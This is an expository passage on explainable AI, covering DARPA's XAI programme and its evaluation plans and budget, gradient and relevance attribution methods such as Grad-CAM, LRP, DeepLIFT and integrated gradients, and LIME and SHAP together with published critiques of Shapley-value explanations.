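Gunning and Aha thought automatic measures of explainability would be convenient, but insisted that an explanation's effectiveness depends on how it helps people, so measuring it requires experiments with them. DARPA planned three levels of testing. Developers could run automated checks as often as they liked. They could test explanations perhaps monthly with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and hold more intensive trials with people once a year. These resemble the three levels that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in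 2017, although DARPA distinguished its levels mainly by how often a team could run each one.

Gunning and Aha describe four experimental conditions. Some users would work with the new system and its explanations, some with the same system and only partial explanations, and some with the same system and no explanations. Others would use a leading conventional system that could not produce explanations. The comparison with the conventional system matters because a team might have made its model less accurate to make it explainable. The explanations might then help users only enough to make up for the weaker model, so that they did no better than users of the conventional system.

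DARPA also hoped for a computational theory of explanation that could predict the outcome of such experiments. It gave this work to a twelfth team, led by Robert Hoffman at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. Its members included William Clancey, who had studied the failings of MYCIN's explanations in the 1980s. The team would review the psychological literature, then turn the theories into a program that could make these predictions. In the team's early outline, an explanation improves the user's mental model, a better mental model improves performance, and the user's initial trust or mistrust gives way to appropriate trust.

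A program like that would have let researchers screen new explanation methods without recruiting people for every test. But the plan seems to have become less definite. Gunning and Aha's 2019 schedule mentions only a "model of explanation", though that year's budget document, DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), still includes a computational model.

### The schedule and the money

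The first phase was to last 18 months, and the teams would test their systems on problems they had chosen themselves. In the second phase, which was to last 30 months, they would test them in two more rounds on common problems defined by an independent government evaluator, the Naval Research Laboratory. At the end they would hand over their software as toolkits for others to use.

Testing teams on the same problems is important because a team that chooses its own may do well simply by choosing an easy one. DARPA originally called the second phase "Comparative Evaluations". By 2019, Gunning and Aha were calling it "Government Evaluations" and wrote that the developers and the evaluator would both select the problems, which could make the teams harder to compare.

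DARPA's budget documents list the programme separately. The US fiscal year begins in October of the previous calendar year, so fiscal 2017 covers only about the first five months of research.

| Fiscal year | Amount for XAI | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $11.00 million | Budget document of May 2017 |
| 2018 | $17.45 million | Budget document of March 2019 |
| 2019 | $18.83 million | Budget document of March 2019 |
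| 2020 | $26.05 million | Request made in March 2019 |

These amounts add up to about $73 million, but that is not the programme's final cost because the 2020 figure is a request and 2021 is missing. Requests can differ a good deal from later figures. In 2017 DARPA asked for $23.84 million for fiscal 2018, over $6 million more than the amount in the table. Gunning told applicants in 2016 that he expected eight to twelve teams at $800,000 to $2 million a year each. The entries are broadly consistent with that estimate, which would come to about $9 million to $22 million a year for eleven teams.

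### What DARPA took for granted

DARPA assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, although one of its examples, the accurate rule lists of Letham and colleagues, was evidence against it. Cynthia Rudin, who helped develop those rule lists, later became a leading critic of DARPA's chart of the trade-off. How much accuracy a simple model loses also depends on whether the data are tables or photographs. A single chart for all tasks does not show that difference, and it could lead a bank to assume that it needs a black box, and methods for explaining it, without first trying a rule list.

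DARPA also assumed that the person who needs an explanation is the system's user. At the bank, this is the loan officer, who wants to know whether to accept the network's recommendation. An explanation that helps the loan officer may be of little use to a refused applicant who wants to contest the decision or apply again. Some users may not need an explanation at all, since an analyst with hundreds of recommendations to check may have no time to read the reasons. DARPA allowed for this in its tests, as its call for proposals acknowledged that explanations could improve or worsen users' performance.

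Trust was the programme's most prominent goal, but Gunning and DARPA's budget documents emphasised different aspects of it. Gunning wrote that users should "appropriately trust" AI systems, which includes distrusting them when they are likely to be wrong. In its budget documents, DARPA argued that systems must explain themselves for developers, users and senior leaders to feel confident enough to deploy them. But thorough engineering studies can also give people that confidence, as with aircraft collision avoidance. The two aims conflict when a system is bad, because a good explanation should make a commander less willing to deploy it.

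## How do gradient and relevance methods trace a prediction to its input?

Researchers had published most of the standard gradient and relevance methods by the time DARPA's teams started work in May 2017. These feature attribution methods use a network's weights to score each pixel, word or table column for its part in one prediction. They start at the output and work back through the layers. Many differ mainly in how they treat the nonlinear step, usually a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

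### The gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a linear image classifier, where the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score S with respect to the pixels, ∂S/∂x. Each derivative measures how fast the score for a class such as "dog" changes as one pixel value rises slightly. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute values of these derivatives, kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel, and drew the result as a saliency map.

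Computing the map takes little computation beyond a single backward pass through the network. This pass uses backpropagation, the algorithm already used in training, to carry derivatives from the output back to the pixels. To test whether the maps could locate objects, the team used them to draw boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Allowed five guesses per image, their method failed on 46.4 per cent of images, against 29.9 per cent for the winner. But the winner had trained on the objects' locations, while the team's network had trained only on labels for whole images.

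Gradient maps look speckled, with bright pixels scattered across the picture. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggested in *SmoothGrad* that the speckle comes from sharp local fluctuations in the gradient. When they moved from one image towards another that looked identical to a person, the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated sharply, although the network classified every image correctly. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and its slope can jump wherever two pieces meet.

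SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by adding random noise to copies of the image, computing a map for each copy and averaging the maps. Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked best, and more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. The researchers had to judge this by eye because no one knows what the correct map looks like. They also admitted that the speckle might be faithful, since scattered pixels could really be central to the network's decision. In that case, smoothing would make the explanation more plausible but less faithful. *AdaptGrad* (2024) finds that the added noise also pushes some pixels outside the range of valid values, which puts new noise into almost every map.

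### Changing the backward pass

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus used a deconvolutional network to trace a unit's activity back to the pixels. It sets all other activations in the unit's layer to zero and runs the layers in reverse. Convolutional networks often shrink their internal maps by keeping only the largest value in each small area. The deconvolutional network records where each of those values came from and puts it back there, then replaces negative values with zero and applies the layer's filters in flipped form. It repeats this until it reaches the pixels. In one case, the photographs that most activated a group of units seemed to have little in common, but the method showed that the units responded to grass in the background.

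Simonyan and colleagues showed that this procedure is almost the same as computing a gradient, except at the ReLU. The gradient stops there if the ReLU's input was negative when the network made its prediction, while the deconvolutional network stops any backward signal that is itself negative, whatever the ReLU's input was.

In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) combined the two rules in a method called guided backpropagation, which stops the signal if either value is negative. It produces much sharper pictures, but they noted that the result is no longer a true gradient. Discarding negative signals can also hide pixels that lower the score. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) showed in *Grad-CAM* that, for a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" look nearly identical, so they can't explain why the network chose one label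 over the other.

Selvaraju and colleagues gave up fine detail to get maps that depend on the class. They used the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each one records where in the image a particular learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM works as follows:

1. Compute the derivative of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map.
2. Average these derivatives over each map, which gives one weight per map.
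3. Multiply each map by its weight and add the maps together.
4. Replace negative values with zero and stretch the result to the size of the image.

Suppose one feature map responds to pointed ears and has a weight of 0.8 for "cat", and another responds to a dog's muzzle and has a weight of −0.5. The weighted sum is positive over the cat's ears and negative over the muzzle, so step 4 removes the muzzle. The weights for "dog" are different, so they produce a different picture.

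The Grad-CAM map is coarse because the grid in a network such as AlexNet has only 14 by 14 cells, so Selvaraju and colleagues also multiplied the map by the guided backpropagation map to recover details such as a cat's stripes. On ImageNet, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps were wrong for 56.5 per cent of top predictions, compared with 61.1 per cent for those drawn from gradient maps of the same network. An earlier method, CAM, did about as well, but it required rebuilding and retraining the network, which raised its classification error by about three percentage points.

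These box tests give high scores to maps that highlight the object. If a network recognises sheep by the grass around them, a faithful map would highlight the grass and score badly.

### When the gradient is zero

The gradient can also miss an important feature completely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input:

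f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2, a small change in x has no effect, so the gradient is 0, even though x is the only input and the output would be 0 if x were 0. This problem is called saturation. SmoothGrad rarely helps, since a little noise seldom brings x back below 1. If the bank's network treats any number of late payments above five as equally bad, anyone relying on the gradient for an applicant with eight would wrongly conclude that late payments played no part in his refusal.

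Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, had already moved away from asking how sensitive the score is to each pixel. They asked how much of the score each pixel accounts for. Their method, LRP, treats the output as a quantity of "relevance" and shares it out layer by layer. By its conservation rule, the relevance in every layer should add up to the output f(x). If unit j has relevance Rⱼ, then unit i in the layer below receives

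Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the activation of unit i times the weight connecting it to j, and zⱼ is the total input to j. Suppose unit j has relevance 6 and its two inputs contribute 4 and −1, a total of 3. The inputs then receive relevance 8 and −2, which add up to the original 6. Negative relevance counts as evidence against the class. When Bach and colleagues applied the same principle to an older type of image classifier, blue sky seemed to count as evidence for an aeroplane.

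Many ways of sharing out relevance satisfy conservation, so conservation alone does not determine the scores. The formula above also gives enormous values when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, leaving zⱼ close to zero. One variant limits these values by adding a small constant to the denominator, but it loses some relevance. Another shares out relevance separately for positive and negative contributions, with weights the user chooses. Users can also apply different rules to different layers of a network. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* describes using one rule for the final layer and another for the convolutional layers to explain classifications of tissue images.

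The basic LRP formula doesn't solve the saturation problem. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out that, apart from a scaling factor, the original LRP rules amount to multiplying the gradient by the input, so the score is zero wherever the gradient is zero. In the example, the whole output of 1 comes from the constant term, so x receives no relevance unless the user also shares out the constant's relevance.

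Shrikumar and colleagues proposed DeepLIFT, which compares the input with a neutral reference input. Its scores for the input features add up to the difference between the two outputs. At each ReLU, DeepLIFT replaces the slope with a ratio, the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in its input. With a reference of x = 0 and an actual input of x = 2, the value entering the ReLU falls from 1 to −1, a change of −2. The value leaving it falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1, so the ratio is 0.5. The two minus signs in the formula for f cancel, so x receives a score of 0.5 × 2 = 1, the whole change in output. DeepLIFT also needs only one backward pass once it has the reference activations.

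### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues thought that experiments could not settle which method was best. Covering the pixels that a method scores highest may lower the class score because the method found the right pixels, or only because the covered image is unnatural. They therefore started from axioms, properties that any good method should have.

Their sensitivity axiom deals with saturation. If an input differs from a baseline (their term for the reference) in one feature, and the two outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. The plain gradient fails this test, and so does guided backpropagation. Implementation invariance requires that two networks which give the same output for every input also give the same scores. DeepLIFT and LRP fail here. Consider these two networks:

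- ReLU(ReLU(a) − 1 − ReLU(b))
- ReLU(ReLU(a − 1) − ReLU(b))

The two networks compute the same function. For a = 3 and b = 1, with a baseline of zeros, both output 1, yet DeepLIFT's ratio rule gives a and b scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network, and 2 and −1 in the second. The refused applicant would have reason to object if his explanation depended on a detail that could never affect a decision. But an engineer studying how the network computes its output might want to see that difference.

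Integrated gradients satisfies both axioms. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and accumulates the gradient along the way. The score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average gradient along the line, where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the line runs from x = 0 to x = 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1. The plain gradient gave 0 because it used only the slope at the input.

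The method also satisfies completeness, meaning that the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference in output between the input and the baseline. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line, and users can check the result by comparing the total of the scores with this difference. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5 per cent of the difference. If the total is further off, users can add more points.

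The researchers found the method useful for debugging. In a network that predicts the activity of molecules, several atoms received identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours, which led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design. In another network, which classified questions by the type of answer they need, the name "charles" counted as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

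Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that treats interchangeable features equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to Sundararajan and colleagues' uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness from four different sets of axioms. Even with axioms, reasonable methods can disagree. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley values, an idea from game theory, split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

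### What the baseline does

In the bank's logistic regression, each input's attribution depends on the baseline. The score z is a weighted sum, so DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both multiply each weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline value. The baseline could be a row of zeros, meaning no late payments, no debts and no credit history, or it could be a typical approved applicant with one late payment, debts at 50 per cent of income and eight years of history.

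| Feature | Refused applicant | Score against zeros | Score against a typical approved applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 2 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| Debts | 40 per cent of income | −1.2 | +0.3 |
| Credit history | 3 years | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Total | | −2.1 | −0.8 |

Compared with a baseline of zeros, his debts are one of the two main reasons for the refusal. Compared with the typical applicant, they count in his favour, and his short credit history becomes a reason against him. Both columns are faithful to the model and complete, but they use different baselines, so a bank that shows him only one has chosen the comparison for him. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

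For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a black baseline because it contains no objects and the network gives it a score near zero. But the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, which is zero for any black pixel, so if the network correctly identifies a black ball, the ball's pixels receive zero attribution. A white baseline has the same effect on white objects. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that each baseline reflects a different assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing, and that changing the baseline can significantly alter the interpretation.

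Researchers have tried several ways around this. One is to average the scores from a black and a white baseline. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) proposes another that doesn't require choosing a baseline. Expected Gradients averages over many baselines from the training data, and DeepSHAP does the same for DeepLIFT. The scores then add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction, according to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023). That suits the loan applicant, who probably wants to know how he differs from other applicants. This approach works less well for images, where *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) found that Expected Gradients often overstates the importance of irrelevant background.

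The line between the baseline and the input can also cause problems, because intermediate images, such as a half-darkened photograph, may produce noisy gradients. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) reduces this noise by following a different path, which brings in the least important pixels first.

### Speed, access and present use

Of these methods, only CAM requires retraining. The gradient, LRP, DeepLIFT and Grad-CAM need about one backward pass each, while SmoothGrad and integrated gradients need tens or hundreds. By comparison, covering an image patch by patch requires running the network once per patch.

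Gradient and relevance methods require access to the inside of the network. The bank can compute gradients for its own model, but the refused applicant can't, and neither can a customer who uses a language model only through a company's website. Gradient methods also need a model whose output changes smoothly enough to have a useful slope. A decision tree's output changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

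These methods need some adaptation for transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long row of numbers. Integrated gradients gives each number a score, and users add up the scores across the row to get one score per token. The usual baseline is a row of zeros, which matches no real word. LRP needs new rules because its basic formula assumes fixed weights, whereas a transformer's attention layers multiply together two quantities that both depend on the text. AttnLRP, published in 2024, supplies such rules. Image transformers have no convolutional feature maps, so users of Grad-CAM can arrange the tokens for the image patches in a grid instead.

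A tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, recommends integrated gradients for debugging models and finding skewed data. The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues found that feature attribution is still common in practice, though their figure also includes methods that don't use gradients. Some of the older gradient methods later failed tests of faithfulness, but researchers in mechanistic interpretability now use similar calculations to score the features inside a network.

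## How do LIME and SHAP explain a model from its inputs and outputs?

Unlike gradient methods, LIME and the general version of SHAP need only a model's inputs and outputs, so the same software works on a neural network, a random forest or a model that a supplier keeps secret.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A model can be too complicated to summarise as a whole and still behave simply around one particular input. LIME therefore fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one, in that neighbourhood only. It works as follows:

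1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise. In a text these are words. In a photograph they are superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make thousands of altered copies by removing parts at random, for example by greying out superpixels.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
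5. Fit a linear model to the outputs, using at most K of the parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the model, x is the input and g is a candidate surrogate from a family G, such as linear models. Ω(g) penalises complexity. In the usual version it is infinite if g uses more than K parts and zero otherwise. L is the surrogate's error near x:

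L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Each altered copy is z, and z′ records in ones and zeros which parts it still contains. D is the distance between the copy and the original, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so LIME first picks them with lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one from a large image network took about ten minutes.

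To check whether LIME's explanations were faithful to the model, Ribeiro and colleagues trained small models that used at most ten features for any one prediction, so they knew which features LIME should identify. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of them. This is good evidence of faithfulness, but only for models simple enough to be understood without LIME.

The LIME paper also explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, 99 per cent of them in the atheism group. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3 per cent. A version trained without many of the misleading words reached 69.0 per cent on those pages, although it had done worse on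 the original test. Most of the people recruited online, who had no training in machine learning, could tell from the explanations which version would do better.

In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell huskies from wolves using 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including a husky in snow labelled "wolf" and a wolf without snow labelled "husky", then showed the same photographs again with LIME's explanations.

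| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped the students find the fault. But the researchers had planted it, and the students saw no explanations from a sound classifier, so the experiment doesn't show whether explanations would also have made them distrust a sound one.

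### What changes LIME's answer

The result depends on several choices, which the user makes or leaves to the software's defaults. In the earlier example, the applicant has eight late payments and the network treats any number above five as equally bad. If the engineer makes the altered copies by changing the numbers in the applicant's row, a small σ puts nearly all the weight on copies with six or more late payments, and the surrogate gives late payments a coefficient of about zero. With a large σ, copies with one or two late payments also count, and the coefficient becomes clearly negative. Both surrogates describe the network correctly, but over different distances, and the applicant's question doesn't determine which distance is right.

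LIME also generates the copies at random, so two runs on the same input can give different coefficients and even select different features. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that fitting the surrogate introduces uncertainty that users should not ignore. For photographs, the explanation also depends on how the image is divided into superpixels, because LIME can only assign a weight to a whole patch. RISE, a later method from DARPA's programme, covers images with random masks instead. Patches cannot explain some behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", which depends on the colour of the whole picture. And if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, no linear surrogate will be faithful.

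In 2018 the same three researchers published Anchors, which produces a rule instead of coefficients. It looks for a few conditions that keep the prediction the same in nearly all altered copies, however the other features change. For the bank's logistic regression, a rule might be that the model refuses anyone with at least two late payments and no more than three years of credit history. Unlike a coefficient, the rule shows an applicant which cases the explanation covers. But it can have exceptions. Someone with exactly two late payments, three years of history and debts at 20 per cent of income meets the conditions and still gets the loan.

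### Dividing the credit

SHAP starts from a problem in game theory. Several players earn a sum of money together, and we want to divide it according to what each contributed. A player's contribution depends on who has already joined, so in 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging it over every order in which the players could join.

In an explanation, the features are the players and the model's output is the money. Suppose a model gives a probability of repayment of 0.50 with no information about an applicant, 0.70 with only his income, 0.60 with only his debt and 0.90 with both. Income adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes after debt, so its score is the average, 0.25. Debt adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its score is 0.15. The two scores add up to 0.40, the full rise from 0.50 to 0.90. Income alone would raise the output by 0.20 and debt alone by 0.10.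 The Shapley value splits the remaining 0.10, which appears only when the model has both features, equally between them.

For n features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, v(S) is the model's output given only the features in S, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With two features, this share is always one half.

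Shapley's method is the only one that divides the full amount among the players while satisfying three axioms. Two players who always add the same amount get the same score (symmetry). A player who never adds anything gets zero (dummy). If two games are added together, each player's score is the sum of their scores in the two games (additivity).

Statisticians had used Shapley values to analyse linear regression since at least 2001, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko had used them to explain individual predictions since 2010. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed how they relate to other methods. They noticed that LIME, DeepLIFT, LRP and three earlier Shapley methods all produce explanations of the same form, a starting value plus one number per feature:

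g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φ_M z′_M

Each z′ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is missing, and M is the number of features. Lundberg and Lee asked for three properties. The numbers must add up to the model's actual output (local accuracy). A missing feature must get zero (missingness). If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, that feature's score must not fall (consistency). Only the Shapley values have all three properties, and Lundberg and Lee called the result SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations.

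LIME's usual settings don't produce these values, but Lundberg and Lee proved that a different weighting does. It requires dropping the complexity penalty and weighting each altered copy by

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) × k × (M − k) ]

where k is the number of features present in the copy and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. With four features, a copy that keeps one gets a weight of 0.25, a copy that keeps two gets 0.125 and a copy that keeps three gets 0.25 again. So a copy that has lost nearly everything counts as much as one that has lost a single feature, whereas LIME gives most weight to copies close to the original. Both methods explain one prediction, but "local" means something different in each. A SHAP score compares the input with the average case and does not describe the model's behaviour nearby.

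Lundberg and Lee also tested whether the scores match how people divide credit. In one story, three men earned $5 because the best of them answered five questions correctly, while the others answered four and none. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. In this story and another about symptoms of an illness, people's answers agreed with SHAP much more than with LIME or DeepLIFT. This is evidence that the scores are plausible, but it doesn't show that they are faithful to a complicated model.

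### Avoiding the exponential cost

The formula requires the model's output for every subset of features. Each extra feature doubles the number of subsets, so thirty features have more than a billion. Practical versions of SHAP therefore avoid evaluating every subset.

KernelSHAP uses the weighted regression above on a sample of subsets. It works with any model, and Lundberg and Lee found it needed fewer model runs than earlier sampling methods to reach the same accuracy. For a linear model with independent features, each feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, so no sampling is needed. DeepSHAP, the version for neural networks, adapts DeepLIFT's backward pass.

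TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues published in 2018, works on decision trees and on models that combine many trees. If a feature is known, the algorithm follows the applicant's branch at each split on that feature. If it is unknown, the algorithm follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each by the share of training cases that went that way. Repeating this for every subset of features would take exponential time, so TreeSHAP keeps track of all the subsets together as it moves down the tree. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) describes its running time as low-order polynomial. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) presents a faster algorithm that uses weighted logical formulas, which have short expressions for their Shapley values.

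Models that combine decision trees are among the most common for tabular data, so TreeSHAP made exact scores quick to compute where many companies needed them. SHAP's charts were also convenient, because they start at the average output and add one bar per feature until they reach the prediction. By May 2025 Lundberg and Lee's paper had more than 34,000 citations, according to a passage quoted in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026).

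### What does it mean for a feature to be absent?

The calculation requires the model's output when only some of the features are known, but most models can't run with missing values. The software has to fill them in, and researchers disagree about how.

One option is a conditional expectation, E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], which averages the output over people who share the applicant's known features. The alternative is an interventional expectation, E[f(x_S, X_rest)], which keeps the known features fixed and draws the others from applicants in general, even if the resulting combination is unrealistic.

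Conditional and interventional expectations can give different SHAP values when features are correlated. Suppose a model uses only income and gives 0.80 to people with high incomes and 0.40 to everyone else. Half of all applicants have high incomes, and they all live in one postcode, where nobody else lives. The average output is 0.60. With conditional expectations, knowing either the income or the postcode of a high-income applicant raises the expected output to 0.80, so each feature gets 0.10, although the model never uses the postcode. With interventional expectations, income gets 0.20 and the postcode gets zero.

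Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe the choice as a catch-22. Some researchers want the postcode to get credit, because an auditor looking for discrimination needs to know when one feature stands in for another. But Merrick and Taly considered it a paradox to credit a feature that has no effect on the output. The two sides are answering different questions. Of the two scores, the interventional one describes what the model itself computes.

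But interventional scores rely on filling the gaps with other people's data, which creates impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The training data contained no such cases, so the model's outputs for them may be arbitrary, yet those outputs affect the scores. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial cases that KernelSHAP uses, so that the explanations made the models look fair.

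The software blurs the distinction between conditional and interventional SHAP values. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional expectations, but KernelSHAP fills in missing feature values as if the features were independent, so it estimates interventional values. Kumar and colleagues class the original TreeSHAP as conditional, while Dwiyanti and colleagues describe the same kind of calculation as interventional. In practice, the calculation gives no credit to a feature that never appears in the trees, even if that feature is strongly correlated with one that does.

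Conditional scores also depend on which features the user lists. In the earlier example, income got 0.25 and debt 0.15. If the table records debt twice, once in euros and once in dollars, the formula that Kumar and colleagues derive for duplicated features gives income about 0.27 and each debt column about 0.07. Income now seems more important and debt less important, even with debt's two scores added together, although the model's predictions are the same for every applicant.

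Frye and colleagues proposed using knowledge of causes to settle such cases. If one feature causes another, their method averages only over orders in which the cause comes before the effect, so a redundant effect gets no credit. The method gives up the symmetry axiom, and its scores depend on how much the user knows, or thinks they know, about the causes. Reviewers at NeurIPS in 2020 heatedly debated a paper on restricting the averages in this way, partly over the difference between the causes of a prediction and the causal relationships in the data.

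Some of Kumar and colleagues' objections apply even when the features are independent. If a model multiplies together features that each average zero, SHAP gives every feature an equal share of the output. For inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5, even though one input is a hundred times larger. The equal split is defensible because the expected output is zero unless both inputs are known, but it would mislead anyone who reads the scores as a guide to which feature is unusual.

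The scores are an equally poor guide to action. Take the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A person with x = 1 gets 2, the highest possible output, and the average output is 0, so x receives a score of 2. Since the score is positive and x is above average, the person might try to raise x further, but any change would lower the output. Kumar and colleagues concluded that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of importance and advised using them only where they have a clear interpretation.

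### Irrelevant features with large scores

Xuanxiang Huang and João Marques-Silva went further and argued that even exact Shapley scores are wrong for some models. They first made this argument in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (February 2023). *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) then proved that the problem can occur in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables.

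Relevance can be defined logically. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Unlike the rules from Anchors, these sets allow no exceptions. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) gives an example in which a feature that is irrelevant by this definition gets the largest score.

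Létoffé and colleagues give a model with just two features:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

We want to explain the output for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. When x₁ is 1, x₂ doesn't affect the output, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. If all four rows are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Learning x₁ first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, while learning it after x₂ lowers it from 1.25 to 1. The score is the average of the two changes, so x₁ gets 0. Learning x₂ first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25, and learning it second changes nothing, so x₂ gets 0.25.

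The calculation breaks none of Shapley's axioms, because x₂ does affect the output when x₁ is 0. By Shapley's method, 0.25 is x₂'s correct share of the rise from 0.75 to 1. But few people would understand a chart with a bar for x₂ and none for x₁ that way. If they wanted to know what could change this prediction, the chart would point them to the wrong feature.

The same problem occurs outside invented tables. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, examined two published decision trees, one for a medical diagnosis and one for judging whether fruit is ripe. An irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for 151 of 768 inputs in the medical tree (19.7 per cent) and 82 of 486 in the fruit tree (about 17 per cent). In five models built from public datasets, the share ranged from 11.5 to 33.3 per cent. The trees' totals cover every possible combination of features,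 including symptoms that may never occur together, and the scores treat all combinations as equally likely, so the rate among real patients could be quite different.

Huang and Marques-Silva also answered critics of their earlier papers, some of whom said that Shapley scores and logical relevance measure different things. They replied that they could think of no meaning for the scores that would not mislead people in such cases, and that Štrumbelj and Kononenko had promised a score of zero for a feature with no influence on the prediction. The critics have a point, because "influence" can refer to the whole model or to this one input, and x₂ has influence only in the first sense. But users are rarely told which sense a chart uses. Others suggested that scores measured against a baseline might do better, but Huang and Marques-Silva replied that their first experiments showed even more problems.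 Others had objected that models with a few discrete values are unrealistic, and Létoffé and colleagues have since given examples with continuous features and outputs.

Their remedy keeps Shapley's formula but defines v(S) as 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction and 0 if they are not. In the table above, x₁ then gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0. A feature's score is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) adds that these scores are always the same for two trees that make the same predictions.

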